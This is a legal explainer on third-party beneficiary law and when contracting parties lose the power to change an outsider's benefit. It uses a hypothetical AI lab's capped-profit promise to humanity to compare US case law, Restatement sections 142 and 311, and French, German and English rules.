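# Third-party beneficiary rights and the power to change a contract: can AI labs' founding and investor agreements be locked for the public?

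## What can an outsider claim under other people's contract?

A contract ordinarily gives rights only to the people who made it. Third-party beneficiary law covers the exceptions, in which someone who neither signed the contract nor paid for it can sue to make a party keep a promise. For example, if a life insurance policy names the policyholder's niece as beneficiary and the insurer refuses to pay her, she can sue the insurer herself.

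Suppose a company developing artificial intelligence (an AI lab) raises money from investors who may take profits up to a fixed ceiling. The lab promises them that it will spend everything it earns beyond the ceiling for the benefit of humanity. Five years later, the business looks far more valuable than anyone expected, and the lab and the investors sign an amendment that removes both the ceiling and the promise. Has anybody else lost something that a court would protect? The example is invented, but OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has changed its agreements repeatedly, and people have gone to court over its founding promises.

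### Privity, and two New York cases that broke with it

Traditionally, an outsider could not sue on other people's contract because the outsider lacked privity, the relationship between the parties that lets one of them sue another on it. In *Seaver v. Ransom* (1918), the New York Court of Appeals gave two grounds for the old rule. The outsider had given nothing in exchange for the promise (in legal terms, had supplied no consideration). And since nobody could enforce the contract against the outsider, the outsider should not be able to enforce it against anybody else. Later writers have been more critical of privity. Open Casebook's *Third Party Beneficiaries*, a chapter for law students, describes it as "a sort of mystical absolute", which judges invoked without asking why the lack of it should defeat a claim.

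The landmark American case against privity is *Lawrence v Fox*, decided by the New York Court of Appeals in 1859. Holly lent Fox $300 and mentioned that he owed Lawrence the same sum and had agreed to repay it the next day. Fox promised to pay Lawrence directly but never did. Lawrence, who had taken no part in the conversation, sued Fox, and a Buffalo jury awarded him $344.66, the loan with interest. On appeal, Fox argued that he had made no promise to Lawrence.

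Six of the eight judges ruled for Lawrence. Judge Gray, writing for them, drew on the law of trusts, under which someone who takes money to hold for another person owes that person a duty. Gray thought Fox was just as plainly bound, because he had taken Holly's money in return for a promise to pay Lawrence. He added that even if a stricter reading of the rules would lead to a different result, courts should not attempt one "in the face of manifest justice". Two of the six preferred to treat Holly as Lawrence's agent, a theory that leaves privity largely intact.

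Fox also argued that Lawrence could not own a claim that Holly was free to cancel by releasing Fox from the promise. This argument bears directly on the lab. Gray answered that the case did not require a ruling on this, though he doubted that Holly had any such power. Judge Comstock, in dissent, was sure that Holly did. He reasoned that the arrangement was between Holly and Fox and "under their exclusive control", so they could have annulled the promise and picked another creditor to receive the money. The court let Lawrence sue but did not settle what would have happened if Holly and Fox had changed their minds first.

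New York's judges limited the right they had given outsiders to enforce a contract. In *Vrooman v. Turner* (1877), which Open Casebook reprints, a buyer of mortgaged land promised the seller that she would pay off the mortgage. The lender could not hold her to that promise, because the seller had never personally owed the debt. The court held that an outsider could enforce a promise only if the person who had obtained it owed him some debt or duty.

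Marion Seaver had no such debt to rely on. Her aunt, Mrs. Beman, was dying, and Mrs. Beman's husband, a judge, had drawn up a will for her that gave him the use of her house for life and then left it to an animal charity. Mrs. Beman wanted Marion to have the house but feared she would die before she could sign a new will. Judge Beman promised that if she signed this one, he would leave Marion enough in his own will to make up the difference. Mrs. Beman signed, but the judge left Marion nothing when he died, and she sued his executors for $6,000, the value of the house.

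The New York Court of Appeals let her recover, over three dissents. New York courts had already allowed wives, fiancées and children to enforce promises that a husband or parent had obtained for them, and the majority saw no sensible line between a child and "a beloved and favorite niece". It also noted that New York courts had upheld claims under contracts that towns made to protect their inhabitants. Those cases matter when the beneficiary is the public at large.

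There was also a practical reason to let Marion sue, which *An "App" for Third Party Beneficiaries* (Epstein, Cook and colleagues, 2016) explains. If Mrs. Beman's estate had sued over the broken promise, its damages would have been zero, since the money was never going to come to the estate. Marion had lost $6,000. Unless she could sue, the judge's heirs could have ignored his promise and paid nothing. The lab's promise has the same weakness, because if the lab quietly keeps the surplus it owes humanity, the investors lose nothing and may well gain.

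### Who counts as an intended beneficiary

In this branch of law, the promisor is the party whose promise the outsider wants to enforce, and the promisee is the party who received that promise. Fox and Judge Beman were promisors, and Holly and Mrs. Beman were promisees. The labels can be confusing because both sides promise something in most contracts. For the term about humanity, the lab is the promisor and the investors are the promisees, even though the investors also made promises when they put up the money.

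Lawrence was a creditor beneficiary, an outsider to whom the promisee owed a debt. Marion Seaver was a donee beneficiary, someone to whom the promisee wanted to make a gift. Anyone else who would merely have been better off if the parties had performed is an incidental beneficiary and cannot sue, such as a landlord who hoped to rent the lab a bigger building once the investment came through.

These three categories appeared in the first Restatement of Contracts in 1932. A Restatement is a summary of American common law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, and it isn't binding until a court adopts it. Prince (1984), in *Perfecting the Third Party Beneficiary Standing Rule Under Section 302*, compares the 1932 text with its successor. The old definition of a donee included people on whom the promisee meant to confer a right against the promisor,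 even if no gift was intended. Some courts still read the label literally and rejected claims by outsiders who were neither creditors nor recipients of gifts.

The Second Restatement, of 1981, therefore put both groups under one name, intended beneficiaries. Its section 302 sets two conditions. First, recognising a right in the outsider must be "appropriate to effectuate the intention of the parties". Second, either performance must satisfy the promisee's obligation to pay the outsider money, or the circumstances must indicate that the promisee intends to give the outsider the benefit of the performance. Any other beneficiary is an incidental beneficiary.

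The part about debts doesn't apply to the lab's contract, because the investors owe humanity no money. Humanity's claim therefore depends on what the investors intended, and on whether a right to sue fits what the lab and the investors intended together. The section also opens with the words "unless otherwise agreed", so the parties can agree to deny outsiders that right. Commercial lawyers routinely advise clients to include a clause denying rights to third parties, and courts often enforce it.

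Most statements about the intention test are often, but not always, true. Epstein and colleagues surveyed state and federal decisions from 2010 to the start of 2016 and found "no discernible majority rules" on two basic points: whose intention counts, and what that person must have intended.

Courts have differed on whose intention counts. A New York court looked to the promisee when homeowners wanted to sue a roofing subcontractor hired by their general contractor. It said the general contractor's intention governed because the general contractor had paid for the promise, though much of its reasoning concerned what the subcontractor must have known. A federal court in Missouri looked to the promisor instead, in a case where a storage company had sold a couple's belongings over a debt. The wife had signed only as a person with access to the unit, and the court dismissed her contract claim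 because the test, as it understood Missouri law, was whether the promisor meant to assume a direct obligation to her. In Utah, where borrowers sued an appraiser hired by their bank, the court asked what both contracting parties had clearly intended in the written contract.

The second disagreement matters more for a promise to humanity. In a Nevada case, it was enough that a mother had signed a drug rehabilitation contract to benefit her son, who could foreseeably rely on it. A court applying Connecticut law required an intention that the promisor take on a direct obligation to the outsider. It found that intention in an insurance policy that named a bank as the payee for losses, even though the policy disclaimed third-party rights. Arizona's rule was the most demanding. The parties had to intend the benefit, show that intention in the contract, and mean to recognise the outsider as the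 primary party in interest. A man who had lost his share of his ex-wife's stock options when her employer fired her could not meet that test.

A Missouri court opinion that cites the state's 2021 rules still uses the older categories for outsiders: donee, creditor and incidental beneficiaries. Under the opinion, a contract need not name the beneficiary, as long as its terms clearly and directly express an intent to benefit an identifiable person or class.

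The lab's promise could therefore have different legal force from one state to the next. In states that require only an intention to benefit the outsider, a clause about benefiting humanity comes close to meeting the test by its wording alone, though it is a separate question whether a class as large as the public can hold such a right at all. The clause looks weak in states that require the parties to have meant the outsider to have legal rights, because people negotiating an investment may sincerely want to do good without wanting to give the public a right to sue.

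Epstein and colleagues think the word "intent" is itself the problem, and they complain that courts cite earlier decisions but rarely give reasons. They would instead ask whether the promisor had reason to know, when making the contract, that the outsider was an additional possible plaintiff who could recover damages. They concede that this change might not alter many results. But it would focus the test on the promisor's potential liability, which is probably bad for an outsider whose claim would expose the promisor to an unknown number of plaintiffs and an unknown amount of damages.

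### The right comes with the contract's limits

An outsider who passes the test gets a right under other people's contract, subject to that contract's limits. If investors' returns are capped at a hundred times their investment and profits have reached only ten times, the lab owes humanity nothing yet. If the contract excludes certain kinds of damages, the beneficiary can't recover them either. And if the original contract lets the parties change the benefit later, the beneficiary's right is subject to that power from the start.

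The promisor can also raise against the beneficiary any defence it could have raised against the promisee. Justice Bilandic stated this general rule in the Illinois Supreme Court's *Olson v. Etheridge* (1997), reasoning that the beneficiary's rights stem from a contract to which the beneficiary is not a party. *Third-Party Beneficiaries*, another teaching text, gives fraud, mistake and illegality as examples. If the investors had lied to the lab to get the deal, the lab could use that fraud as a defence against the public, even though the public had no part in the lie.

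*Lawrence v Fox* may have nearly ended this way. The legal scholar Anthony Waters, quoted in Open Casebook, found from the trial record that Fox's lawyer had tried to prove that Holly lent the $300 for gambling. The trial judge excluded the testimony. If the jury had heard and believed it, Fox would presumably have had a defence against Holly, and so against Lawrence.

### Breaking a promise and cancelling it

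The lab could stop spending its surplus on humanity in two ways. The first is to leave the contract as it is and not pay. That is a breach, and an intended beneficiary can sue over it, much as Lawrence and Marion Seaver did. The promisee can sue too, because the beneficiary's right does not replace the promisee's, but the promisor will not have to pay twice for the same loss.

The lab can instead get the investors to agree to change the term (a modification) or end it (a discharge). If they agree, nobody has breached the contract. The investors, as promisees, could have complained of a breach, but they have consented, so only the outsider has a grievance. If the outsider sues for the surplus, the lab can use the agreement as a defence and say that it no longer owes any.

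That was the position in *Olson*. Karen Olson and three others had sold their shares in a John Deere dealership in Illinois to buyers who were to pay over several years. One buyer, Dean Etheridge, later sold half of his stake to August Engelhaupt, who promised to take over half of Etheridge's debt and pay the money into the sellers' bank account. In 1986 Engelhaupt instead paid $83,385 to another of Etheridge's creditors, a bank that by then held Etheridge's rights under his contract with Engelhaupt, and the bank accepted it as payment in full. When the sellers sued as beneficiaries, Engelhaupt argued that the bank had discharged his promise.

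Ordinarily, a defence that was good against Etheridge or the bank would also have been good against the sellers. The Illinois Supreme Court explained that vesting is the exception. A beneficiary's right has vested once the contracting parties can no longer modify or discharge it without the beneficiary's consent. Following a standard treatise, the court called vesting "irrelevant" unless the parties have tried to modify or discharge the right. The sellers would not have needed to mention vesting if Engelhaupt had merely stopped paying. But he had paid to be released, with the bank's agreement, so their claim depended on whether their right had vested before that deal.

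## When do the contracting parties lose the power to change the deal?

The lower courts in *Olson* applied an Illinois rule dating from 1884. They concluded that the sellers' right had vested in August 1983, when Engelhaupt and Etheridge signed their contract, so the later deal with the bank could not take it away. Engelhaupt asked the Illinois Supreme Court to replace that rule with section 311 of the Second Restatement, under which the sellers might have had no protected right.

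### Immediate vesting

The old Illinois rule came from *Bay v. Williams*. Camelia Williams had sold land to Newman and Sissons, partly on credit. They resold it to George Bay, who promised in the deed to pay what they still owed her. Five years later Bay persuaded Sissons to release him from that promise, but Newman, who was going through bankruptcy, declined. When Williams foreclosed, the sale left her $3,559 short, and she tried to recover it from Bay.

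Bay argued that the release should be honoured because an outsider's right did not vest until she sued, or until she accepted the promise or relied on it. Alternatively, Bay argued, the promise only protected Newman and Sissons against loss, so Williams could enforce it only if they were insolvent or she had some similar ground. The court rejected all of these arguments. In its view, the promise had given Williams an "immediate interest and right", just as if Bay had made it to her in person. From then on she alone controlled it, so Sissons had no power to release Bay from the debt.

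This rule protects beneficiaries without requiring them to do anything. Williams did not have to accept Bay's promise or release the original buyers in return for it. If the same rule applied to the lab and humanity counted as an intended beneficiary, then on the day they signed, the lab and its investors would have lost the power to cut humanity's share. Their amendment five years later could change what they owed each other, but not humanity's claim.

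### The First Restatement's split

In 1932 the American Law Institute accepted immediate vesting for donee beneficiaries but not for creditor beneficiaries. A committee of the Washington State Bar Association reprinted the Institute's rules and official comments in *The American Law Institute's Restatement of the Law of Contracts with Annotations* (1934).

Under section 142, the promisor and promisee cannot release or alter a duty to a donee unless they have reserved the power to do so. Marion Seaver was a donee, so once Judge Beman and his wife had a binding contract, this rule would have stopped them from cancelling his promise, even if Marion had never heard of it.

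Creditors get weaker protection under section 143. A creditor's right also begins when the contract does, but an official comment describes it as "not immediately indefeasible", meaning that the parties can still take it away. They lose that power if the creditor sues on the promise, or materially changes position in reliance on it, before learning of the release. Under section 143, Judge Comstock would have been right that Holly and Fox could cancel the promise to Lawrence, a creditor, but only until Lawrence sued or relied on it.

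It does not matter who tells the creditor about the promise. Suppose Lawrence had heard of it from a bystander and had let Holly leave the state without paying because he expected the money from Fox. Holly and Fox would probably then have lost the power to change the deal.

Section 143 also denies effect to a release that is a fraud on creditors. Fox's promise was valuable to Holly because it would pay off one of Holly's debts. If Holly could not pay everyone he owed, he was not free to release Fox for nothing, even if he meant no harm. Fox could rely on the release only if he had given something in exchange without knowing about Holly's financial difficulties.

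Under the 1932 rules, humanity would be a donee, so its right would have vested at signing unless the contract reserved a power to change it. The rules would protect this gift better than they would protect a debt that the investors owed to somebody else.

### Section 311, clause by clause

The Second Restatement dropped the distinction in 1981, and its section 311 treats all intended beneficiaries much as section 143 had treated creditors. The full text of section 311 appears in *Biggins v. Shore* (1989), a Supreme Court of Pennsylvania case about a widow's income.

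The section first provides that if a term of the promise makes the duty unchangeable, a later release or amendment is ineffective against the beneficiary. For example, the lab and its investors could write that they may not reduce humanity's share even by mutual agreement. Humanity would then have a fixed right from the first day, much as under *Bay*. The term has to be part of the promise, so a later speech by the lab's chief executive calling the commitment permanent would not be enough by itself.

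Without such a term, the parties keep the power to modify or discharge the duty by a later agreement. For donees, this reverses the 1932 rule. If the contract said nothing about changes, Marion Seaver had a secure right under section 142, but under section 311 the Bemans could have cancelled it if they both agreed.

The parties also lose the power to change the duty if the beneficiary acts in time. Suppose the lab's contract named a medical research institute as the first recipient of the surplus. The institute could end the power by materially changing its position "in justifiable reliance on the promise". It would have to do something substantial, such as sign a ten-year lease on a building, and not just expect the money. It would also need good reason to rely on the promise, which would be hard to show if the lab had warned that the terms were still under negotiation.

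The institute could also end the parties' power to change the deal by suing, and section 311 requires it only to bring the suit, not to win. Its other option is to assent to the promise, which the old creditor rule did not provide for. Assent counts only if the lab or the investors asked for it. If the lab wrote to ask whether the institute would accept the money and the institute wrote back to accept, the power would end even though the institute had spent nothing. An unprompted letter of thanks would not end it.

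Whichever it chooses, the institute must act before it is notified of the change. If it signs the lease on Monday and hears on Tuesday that the lab and the investors cancelled the promise last week, its right survives. But it is too late if the institute sues only after hearing of the cancellation.

Stephen Karo, a percussionist, lost on this ground in *Karo v. San Diego Symphony Orchestra Association* (1985), a federal appeal decided by the Ninth Circuit. The orchestra's 1979 agreement with the musicians' union required blind auditions, with candidates behind a screen. Karo learned in 1980 that a percussion chair was open. In February 1982 the orchestra and the union changed the agreement so that musicians with six years' service could get contracts without auditioning, and one of them got the chair. Karo sued in 1983. The court saw no sign that the auditions were meant to benefit people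 like him in particular. Even if they were, it said, the orchestra and the union could still change the agreement, because Karo had only hoped for an audition and did not allege that he had changed his position in reliance on the agreement.

The last part of section 311 covers payments for a release that turns out to be ineffective against the beneficiary. Suppose the lab owes the institute $10 million and pays the investors $2 million to cancel the promise, but the institute has already signed its lease. The institute can claim the $2 million from the investors. The lab's duty falls by whatever the institute receives, so it would still owe $8 million. Under section 142, by contrast, a donee who claimed the payment gave up the right against the promisor altogether, so the institute would have had to choose between the $2 million and its $10 million claim against the lab.

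In the hypothetical amendment, the investors received no cash for giving up the promise to humanity, but the amendment removed the cap on their profits. A court would have to decide whether they received that benefit in exchange for the release and, if so, what it was worth.

### The John Deere dealership

A large amount of money depended on the choice of rule in *Olson*. The sellers' original price was $350,000, payable in yearly instalments with 9 per cent interest. Engelhaupt agreed to pay $88,900 for half of Etheridge's stake, with $9,000 down and a note for the remaining $79,900. The bank held Etheridge's rights under this contract as security for a different debt, and on February 10, 1986, Etheridge told Engelhaupt to pay the bank instead of the sellers. Engelhaupt paid the bank $83,385 to settle the note and another $100 for its remaining interest in the contract.

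The sellers sued in March, claiming $76,500 in unpaid principal plus interest and legal fees. The trial court eventually awarded them $159,375.08 for principal and interest and $22,000 for legal fees, so Engelhaupt owed more than $181,000 on a debt he thought he had settled. He had also asked the trial court to award the sellers the money he had paid to the bank, but the court refused, and he did not challenge that ruling in the state's highest court.

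The Illinois Supreme Court overruled *Bay* and adopted section 311, which it thought gave the parties more freedom and left more room for the facts of each case. It cancelled the award and sent the case back to the trial court. The sellers claimed that they had relied on Engelhaupt's promise, sued in time and properly assented to it, and they could still win by proving any one of these. But Engelhaupt had to have a chance to answer, because the trial judge had decided the case under *Bay* without considering section 311.

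The bank deal came in February and the lawsuit in March, so the trial court would probably need to find out when the sellers first had notice of the deal. The suit would protect them only if they filed it before then. Any reliance would also have to come before notice. The sellers might have shown, for example, that they had not pursued Etheridge for payment while Engelhaupt was paying. Assent would count only if Engelhaupt or Etheridge had asked for it. Even if the sellers failed on every point, they would still have a claim against Etheridge, who remained liable for his original debt after Engelhaupt agreed to take over half of it.

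### The widow's $35

Robert Biggins left a Pennsylvania real estate firm in October 1979 and sold his share to his partners, Shore and Guerra. They agreed to pay him $25,932 in three instalments and, from June 1980, $35 for every settlement (the closing of a property deal). The $35 payments were to go to Robert for his life and then to his wife, Marie, for hers, and she had nobody but the partners to claim them from.

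In June 1982 Robert wrote a memorandum, sealed it in an envelope to be opened only at his death, and gave it to Guerra. The memorandum gave the partners thirty days from hearing of his death to choose between carrying on as agreed and paying $15 per settlement to St. Joseph's Preparatory School in Philadelphia for at least three years. Robert died in May 1984, and Guerra's wife opened the envelope. The partners chose the school, which meant that Marie would get nothing and that they would pay $1,500 instead of $3,500 on a hundred settlements.

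Marie sued and won without a trial, and the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania upheld her victory. Justice Flaherty, who wrote the lead opinion, said that Pennsylvania had followed the rule in section 142 since at least 1837. Marie's right had vested when the parties made the 1979 contract, because Robert had not reserved a power to change it. Flaherty thought it unfair to let Robert destroy his widow's income "from his grave".

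The decision is weaker support for immediate vesting than it first appears. Only six justices took part. Three, including Flaherty, joined the lead opinion, and two more agreed only with the result. Chief Justice Nix joined the opinion but wrote separately, with Justice Zappala's support, that he did not oppose section 311. He objected to applying it to existing contracts after Pennsylvania businesses had relied on the old rule for 150 years. He added that a state with so much interstate business might benefit from adopting the majority rule. Flaherty was therefore the only justice who defended the old rule without qualification.

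Justice Papadakos dissented. He called it "ludicrous" to suggest that Robert or Marie had relied on either Restatement, since neither was a lawyer or had consulted one. He would have adopted section 311, which he thought closer to what people expect of their contracts.

Papadakos did not think that section 311 alone would defeat Marie's claim. Robert's memorandum was an offer to change the contract, and an offer normally lapses when the person making it dies. The partners accepted it only after Robert's death, so there might have been no valid amendment. But Papadakos thought Robert might have given the partners his power to change the contract while he was still alive. That depended on whether Robert could have taken the envelope back. If he could, the memorandum was more like a will and would have to meet the legal requirements for one. Papadakos wanted the trial court to look into this.

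### Each case under the other rule

Under section 311, Marie would not have won immediately, but she might still have won eventually. The 1979 contract did not forbid changes, so Robert and the partners would have kept the power to redirect the $35. A court would first have had to decide whether the memorandum validly changed the contract. If it did, Marie would have had to show either that she relied on the payments before she had notice of the change, perhaps by turning down a job, or that she assented at the request of Robert or the partners. Her lawsuit might also have been enough, if she filed it before anyone told her about the memorandum.

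The sellers in *Olson* would have kept their $181,000 under *Bay*, but probably not under Pennsylvania's version of immediate vesting, because Flaherty's rule protected donees and the sellers were creditors. The 1837 Pennsylvania case he relied on did not even let a creditor sue the promisor. The judges reasoned that the creditor could still pursue the original debtor, and they feared that a promisor liable to both might have to pay twice. Something similar happened to Engelhaupt, who paid Etheridge's bank and then faced a judgment in favour of the sellers.

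### Which states still depart from section 311?

In 1997 the Illinois Supreme Court described section 311 as the majority view and immediate vesting as the rule in "only a handful of states". Papadakos had listed decisions applying the majority rule under the laws of Arizona, California, Colorado, Indiana, Iowa, Maryland, Massachusetts, New York and Oregon. Federal judges interpreting state law issued about half of these decisions, and a state's highest court can always correct their reading of its law.

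California also has a statute that allows an outsider to enforce a contract made expressly for his benefit "at any time before the parties thereto rescind it". The Ninth Circuit quoted the statute in Karo's case before turning to section 311.

Michigan is the clearest exception, because its rule is in a statute, the Michigan Legislature's *Revised Judicature Act of 1961*. Under the text in force in August 2025, a beneficiary's right vests when the promise becomes legally binding on the promisor, unless the contract indicates otherwise. The beneficiary does not have to know about the promise. Marie Biggins would therefore have won in Michigan. Creditors are treated differently. The parties can cancel a creditor's rights by agreement until the creditor takes legal steps to enforce the promise, provided they do not intend to hinder, delay or defraud the creditor. This exception does not mention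 reliance. The sellers in *Olson*, who sued a month after the bank deal, would probably have lost unless they could prove such intent.

The Michigan statute also covers beneficiaries who do not exist yet or cannot yet be identified. Their rights vest when they come into being or become identifiable, and until then the parties can discharge the promise. A promise to humanity presumably includes people not yet born, so even in a state with immediate vesting, the lab and its investors might be free to cancel the promise to those people.

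An Illinois appellate court reached a similar result in 1984, when *Bay* was still the law there. Developers had agreed with a village to pay $135 for each new home into a fund for education. The money would go to School District 15 if the land became part of that district within five years, and otherwise to District 220. Shortly before the deadline, the developers and the village extended it from five years to nine. District 220 argued that its right had already vested. The court held that neither district had a vested right, because nobody could know yet which one would receive the money when the parties made the change.

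Pennsylvania is harder to classify. *Biggins* kept immediate vesting for donees there, but three of the six justices were either open to section 311 or in favour of it. Older lists of states are not much help. About a century ago, Samuel Williston's treatise *The Law of Contracts* cited decisions supporting immediate vesting in Indiana, New York and Colorado, but all three are on Papadakos's list of places that later followed the majority rule. Williston's cases from Missouri and Wisconsin are too old to be good evidence of what courts there would do now.

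### Reserving the power to change

The contract's terms override all these rules. Robert Biggins could have kept control of the $35 payments if the 1979 agreement had said that he might later name someone else to receive them. Marie would then have had a right to the money only if he named no one else. Flaherty relied on this point when he rejected section 311, because he thought the old rule left people just as free to make the contract they wanted. Under either rule they could make the gift permanent or changeable, and the rules differed only when the contract didn't say which it was.

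Life insurance shows how quickly a reserved power can become routine. In the late nineteenth century, according to an official comment on section 311, an ordinary life policy in a number of states belonged to the beneficiary from the moment the insurer issued it. A policyholder who had named a niece could not switch to a nephew without her consent. Insurers then revised their standard forms to reserve the policyholder's power to change the beneficiary. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Modification of the Beneficiary's Rights* (2016) adds that standard policies also let the policyholder borrow against the policy, transfer it or cash it in. The niece can therefore lose her place at any time while the policyholder is alive. But if the parties strike the standard clause from a policy, that may be evidence that they meant the niece's right to be permanent.

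Under section 311, the parties can change the duty until the beneficiary relies, sues or assents, so a reserved power becomes useful after that point. Suppose the lab's contract lets the lab and the investors cancel the institute's payments on ninety days' notice. When the institute takes its lease, it is relying on a promise that already contains that limit. The lab could argue that the institute had no good reason to count on permanent funding, or that any vested right could still be cancelled on ninety days' notice. Under the Michigan statute, too, a vested right remains subject to the contract's conditions and limitations. *Bay* did not deal with a reserved power, but if the promise belongs to the beneficiary as the parties made it, the beneficiary should be bound by any such limit.

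The parties still have to stay within the power they reserved. A power to postpone the institute's payments does not let them cancel those payments, and if the contract requires a charity's board to consent, the lab and the investors cannot act without that consent.

Many commercial contracts contain a general clause allowing the parties to amend them in writing, but it isn't clear that such a clause lets them change an outsider's benefit. According to the official comment on section 142, the parties must ordinarily reserve a power to change a gift "in specific terms". The main exception was for members of fraternal benefit societies, mutual-aid associations that insured their members, who could usually change their beneficiaries without such a clause. Under section 142, then, a general amendment clause would probably not be enough to let the lab and its investors take away humanity's share.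 Under section 311, they could at first do so without the clause. But if somebody entitled to enforce the promise had already relied on it, the lab would have to argue that the general wording covered humanity's share.

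## Why should reliance or assent end that power, and do other legal systems agree?

*Bay* protected Camelia Williams from the moment George Bay made his promise, whereas section 311 would have let the parties change the contract until she acted on the promise. Lawyers have given four main reasons for ending that power at different points. Their results differ most when the beneficiary gave nothing for the promise and never heard of it. Suppose the lab's contract names the medical research institute as the first recipient of the surplus, but nobody tells the institute.

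### A gift the parties have already made

Williston thought that cancelling a promise to a donee was like trying to take back a gift. The promisor has received something in return for the promise and has given the beneficiary a right of her own, so the contracting parties should need her consent to destroy it. He thought her right began when they made the promise, rather than when she heard of it or assented to it. Since a gift can only help the person who receives it, he saw no reason not to presume that she accepts it until she says otherwise.

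Immediate vesting for donees puts this reason into law, and the rule suits the institute well. The institute paid nothing, but the recipient of a gift isn't expected to pay. It also doesn't matter that the institute didn't know about the gift, because the law presumes it would have accepted.

But a promise of a gift is not yet a gift. If an aunt promises her niece $1,000 next month and then changes her mind, the niece ordinarily cannot sue, because she gave nothing in exchange. It seems odd that the niece should get a permanent right if the aunt instead promises somebody else that she will pay the niece. Williston could reply that this other person gave something in exchange for the promise. That explains why the aunt owes that person something, but not why that person can't release her from the promise.

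A New Jersey court took this side in *People's Bank & Trust Co. v. Weidinger*, which Williston cites. The parties had made a contract solely to benefit their children. The court held that either could revoke it until the others had acted on it, and that one party's death had revoked it. The court compared the contract to charitable pledges, which donors can generally withdraw until somebody acts on them. Williston thought the comparison "far from perfect".

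The American contracts scholar Melvin Eisenberg made a broader criticism in 1992. *The Puzzle of the Beneficiary's Bargain*, by the legal philosopher Nicolas Cornell (2015), quotes it. Eisenberg described immediate vesting as a chain of supposed axioms in which no one asks whether the rule makes people better off. According to this chain, the outsider must have a right because the contract gives the outsider something. That right must vest at once because it belongs to its holder, and a vested right by definition can't be taken away.

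*Gift Promises and the Edge of Contract Law* (Geis, 2014) describes how a donor could use third-party beneficiary law to make a binding promise of a gift, which contract law would not normally enforce. The donor would find someone willing to make a contract and promise that person to pay the beneficiary. The promise would bind the donor if the contract made the beneficiary's right irrevocable.

### Loss caused by relying on the promise

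Parties who are free to make a contract are usually free to end it. If an outsider only hoped to gain from the contract, ending it leaves her where she would have been without it. But if the institute has signed a ten-year lease because of the lab's promise, cancellation leaves it worse off than if the lab had promised nothing. On this view, only a loss of that kind justifies limiting the parties' freedom to end the contract.

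Section 311 comes closest to this reason, but it does not protect an institute that has never heard of the contract, because nobody can rely on a promise without knowing about it.

The reason doesn't fit section 311 perfectly. If the institute spends $100,000 preparing for a $10 million grant, cancellation leaves it $100,000 worse off than if the promise had never been made. Yet section 311 preserves its claim to the whole $10 million. The section also protects an institute that has only written back to accept the money, even though doing so costs almost nothing.

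A defender can answer that reliance is often hard to prove. An institute that expects $10 million may stop looking for other donors and then struggle to show who would have given what. Enforcing the whole promise covers such losses, and a written acceptance is decent evidence that the institute has begun to count on the money.

Asking whether reliance was justifiable is also somewhat circular. Whether the institute was right to count on the lab's promise depends partly on whether the lab and the investors were free to cancel it, which is what the court is trying to decide. In practice, courts can avoid this problem by looking at what the parties told the institute and what people in its position normally do.

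### Acceptance

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius argued in 1625 that an outsider's acceptance made the obligation binding, as Cornell reports. The modern Dutch civil code still gives an outsider a right if the contract provides for one and the outsider accepts.

Under article 1206 of the French Civil Code, introduced by the 2016 reform, the beneficiary has a direct right against the promisor as soon as the parties make the contract. But the promisee may revoke the benefit until the beneficiary accepts, and the right becomes irrevocable when the acceptance reaches either party. Under article 1207, only the promisee or the promisee's heirs can revoke, and they do not need the promisor's agreement. Before the institute accepts, the investors could therefore withdraw the promise on their own, but the lab could not.

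The UNIDROIT Principles are a set of model rules for international commercial contracts. Article 5.2.5 allows the parties to modify or revoke the beneficiary's rights until the beneficiary has accepted them or reasonably acted in reliance on them.

Requiring acceptance has the practical advantage of giving everyone a date they can prove. Another argument for it is that nobody should have to receive a benefit they don't want. A charity might not want money from a tobacco company, for example. But a power to refuse would protect the charity just as well, without leaving willing beneficiaries at risk of losing the benefit before they accept.

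It also rewards secrecy, because the lab and the investors can keep the institute from accepting by not telling it about the promise. Under French law, the institute has a right even before it learns of the promise, so if it found out that the lab had simply failed to pay, it could accept and claim the money. But the investors could revoke the promise the day before it found out.

### What the parties were trying to achieve

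Eisenberg would let an outsider sue when the suit is "a necessary or important means" of achieving what the contracting parties wanted from performance. He saw the outsider's claim as a remedy that serves the contract, and he did not think a court first had to find that the outsider had a separate right.

The German Civil Code applies similar reasoning directly to changes. Section 328 lets parties give an outsider the right to demand performance. If they have not settled the details, a court must work them out from the circumstances, especially the contract's purpose. These details include whether the outsider's right arises immediately or only on certain conditions, and whether the parties can cancel or change it without the outsider's consent. The section has no fixed list of events that end the parties' power to make such changes.

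Suppose a father pays a company to support his disabled daughter after his death. The arrangement would be nearly pointless if the company could later pay his executors to release it from that duty, so a court would have good reason to treat the daughter's right as fixed. By contrast, a manufacturer that tells its supplier to deliver parts straight to a customer will want to redirect them if the customer goes bankrupt, and the customer should expect this.

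Not knowing about the right does not by itself count against the institute here. If the lab and the investors wanted to put the surplus beyond their own reach, that purpose supports a permanent right. If they chose the institute only as a convenient place to send the money, they can probably choose another.

But the people who made the contract are the ones who now want to change it. England's privity rule stopped outsiders from suing on a contract. Burrows explains in *Reforming Privity of Contract* that the Law Commission, which recommends reforms of English law, objected to the rule because it was unjust to outsiders and defeated the contracting parties' intentions. If the parties' intention is what matters, it isn't obvious why their old intention should prevail over a new one they share.

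The best answer is that people sometimes bind themselves because they expect to be tempted to back out later. A promise to give away all profits above a ceiling costs nothing until profits reach the ceiling, which is when the lab and its investors will most want to keep the money. A court would still need evidence that they meant to give up the power to change the promise, and many contracts contain none. Of the four approaches, the purpose approach probably best matches what people want from their contracts, but its results are hard to predict.

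### England's mixture of assent and reliance

English law gave outsiders no general right to enforce contracts until the UK's *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999*, which also applies in Wales and Northern Ireland. Under section 1, an outsider can enforce a term if the contract expressly says she can. She can also enforce a term that purports to benefit her, unless the contract, properly read, shows that the parties did not intend her to be able to enforce it. In both cases, the contract must expressly identify her by name, class or description, but she need not exist when the contract is made.

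Under section 2, once an outsider has an enforceable right, the parties need her consent to agree to end the contract, or to change it in a way that removes or alters her entitlement, if one of three things has happened.

The first is that she has communicated her assent to the promisor. She can do this by words or conduct, without being asked. An unprompted letter of thanks from the institute to the lab could therefore be enough in England, though not under section 311. The letter counts only once the lab receives it, and a letter to the investors doesn't count.

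The second is that the promisor knows the beneficiary has relied on the term. The third is that she has relied on it and the promisor, even if unaware of this, could reasonably be expected to have foreseen it. Unlike section 311, the Act does not require her reliance to be material. It also does not list a lawsuit among the events that protect her, though court papers served on the lab would presumably communicate the institute's assent.

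An institute that has never heard of the contract can't do any of these things, so the lab and the investors could cancel its share.

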